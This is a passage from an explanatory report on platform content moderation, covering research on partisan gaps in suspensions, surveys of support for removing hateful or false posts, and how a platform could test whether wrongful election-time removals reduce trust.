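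Appeal results would be misleading. If the software were even-handed and all owners were equally likely to appeal, B's supporters would win about a third of their appeals and A's only 11%. B's campaign could cite this as proof of bias against its side, while A's campaign could point out that its side had three times as many removals.

Mosleh and colleagues did not judge whether each suspension was correct, so their evidence shows that unequal behaviour could explain the gap, not that it explains all of it. Other research, summarised by the science-communication initiative ScienceUpFirst, found political bias in the removals made by Reddit's discussion moderators. Like conservatives, transgender and African-American users experience moderation more often than others, according to research cited in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored. The cause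 may differ between groups, so each gap needs to be checked separately.

These checks also don't test whether the rule itself is fair. A platform could evenly apply a rule that covers mostly one side's falsehoods. Republican panels partly answer this objection, because they show that the judgment about low-quality news did not depend on Democrats.

### The trust a platform loses by leaving posts up

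Platforms that remove too little also risk losing public support. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling people of another ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation "filthy animals" who should be punished. Overall, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France.

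In most countries, people on the right were less likely to want removal, but how people weighed free speech against harm predicted support for removal more consistently. In the United States and Sweden, support was 30 percentage points higher among people who strongly favoured preventing harm than among those who strongly favoured free speech.

Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans whether they would remove posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination. Most preferred to stop harmful falsehoods. Their decisions depended more on how much harm a post could do and whether its author had offended before than on who the author was. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts.

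People can support these removals and still object to wrongful ones. Theocharis and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme post, modelled on an example in X's own rules, that a reviewer would have little trouble judging. The mistakes that cause disputes tend to involve less obvious posts. Political loyalty can also affect these judgments. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert and colleagues (2025) had people act as moderators. Participants wanted harsher penalties for more severe speech, but Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from people who shared their ideology.

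All these surveys measure what people want removed, not how much trust a platform loses by leaving it up. User departures are a closer measure of lost trust, but they have many causes. Theocharis and colleagues note that X's EU user base fell by more than 10.5% after its October 2024 report. According to news reports, many who left cited toxic posts and weaker moderation, but Elon Musk was also openly supporting far-right parties in Europe at the time.

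### What nobody has measured in an election

There is no evidence from actual elections on whether wrongful removals make voters doubt the result. Mosleh and colleagues studied suspensions of accounts from the 2020 campaign but did not study trust. The ten-country survey took place in October and November 2024 (Technical University of Munich, 2025), so it overlapped with the US vote. But it asked about a hateful post, and because it questioned people only once, it can't show whether anyone's trust changed.

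Other studies cover related ground but don't show how wrongful removals affect public trust. *Moderating (Mis)information* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants vote in invented elections and a computer fact-checks some of their posts, flagging them instead of deleting them. Reset.Tech Australia's *Electoral process misinformation* followed 99 posts that the group had reported before Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, many of them claiming that votes were rigged or stolen. This tests how platforms respond to falsehoods, but not what voters believe after seeing them. IFES (2026), an organisation that supports election authorities, uses case studies of the Philippines and Moldova to examine how laws against false information affect voters. More than 105 such laws have come into force worldwide since 2011, so the question extends beyond platforms'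 own rules.

Brazil's 2026 election would be a poor test even with good survey data, because Meta restricted the accounts of the candidate who won. People are more likely to doubt an election that their side lost.

A platform could run a better test with posts it has wrongly removed and is about to restore. It could randomly assign the people who wrote them to receive its usual notice, a specific reason, or a reason with an apology. It could then ask them whether they trust the platform and think the election is fair, and count how often they post in the following month. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in trust would take about 1,570 people per group. If Meta's average precision applied in Brazil, Meta wrongly blocked enough posts in the five days around the first round of the election to fill several groups of that size.

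Measuring how wrongful removals affect trust among people who had nothing removed would require comparing places that a fault affected with similar places that it didn't, using surveys from before and after. Meta's bug of late 2025 might have allowed this if the company had published the dates.
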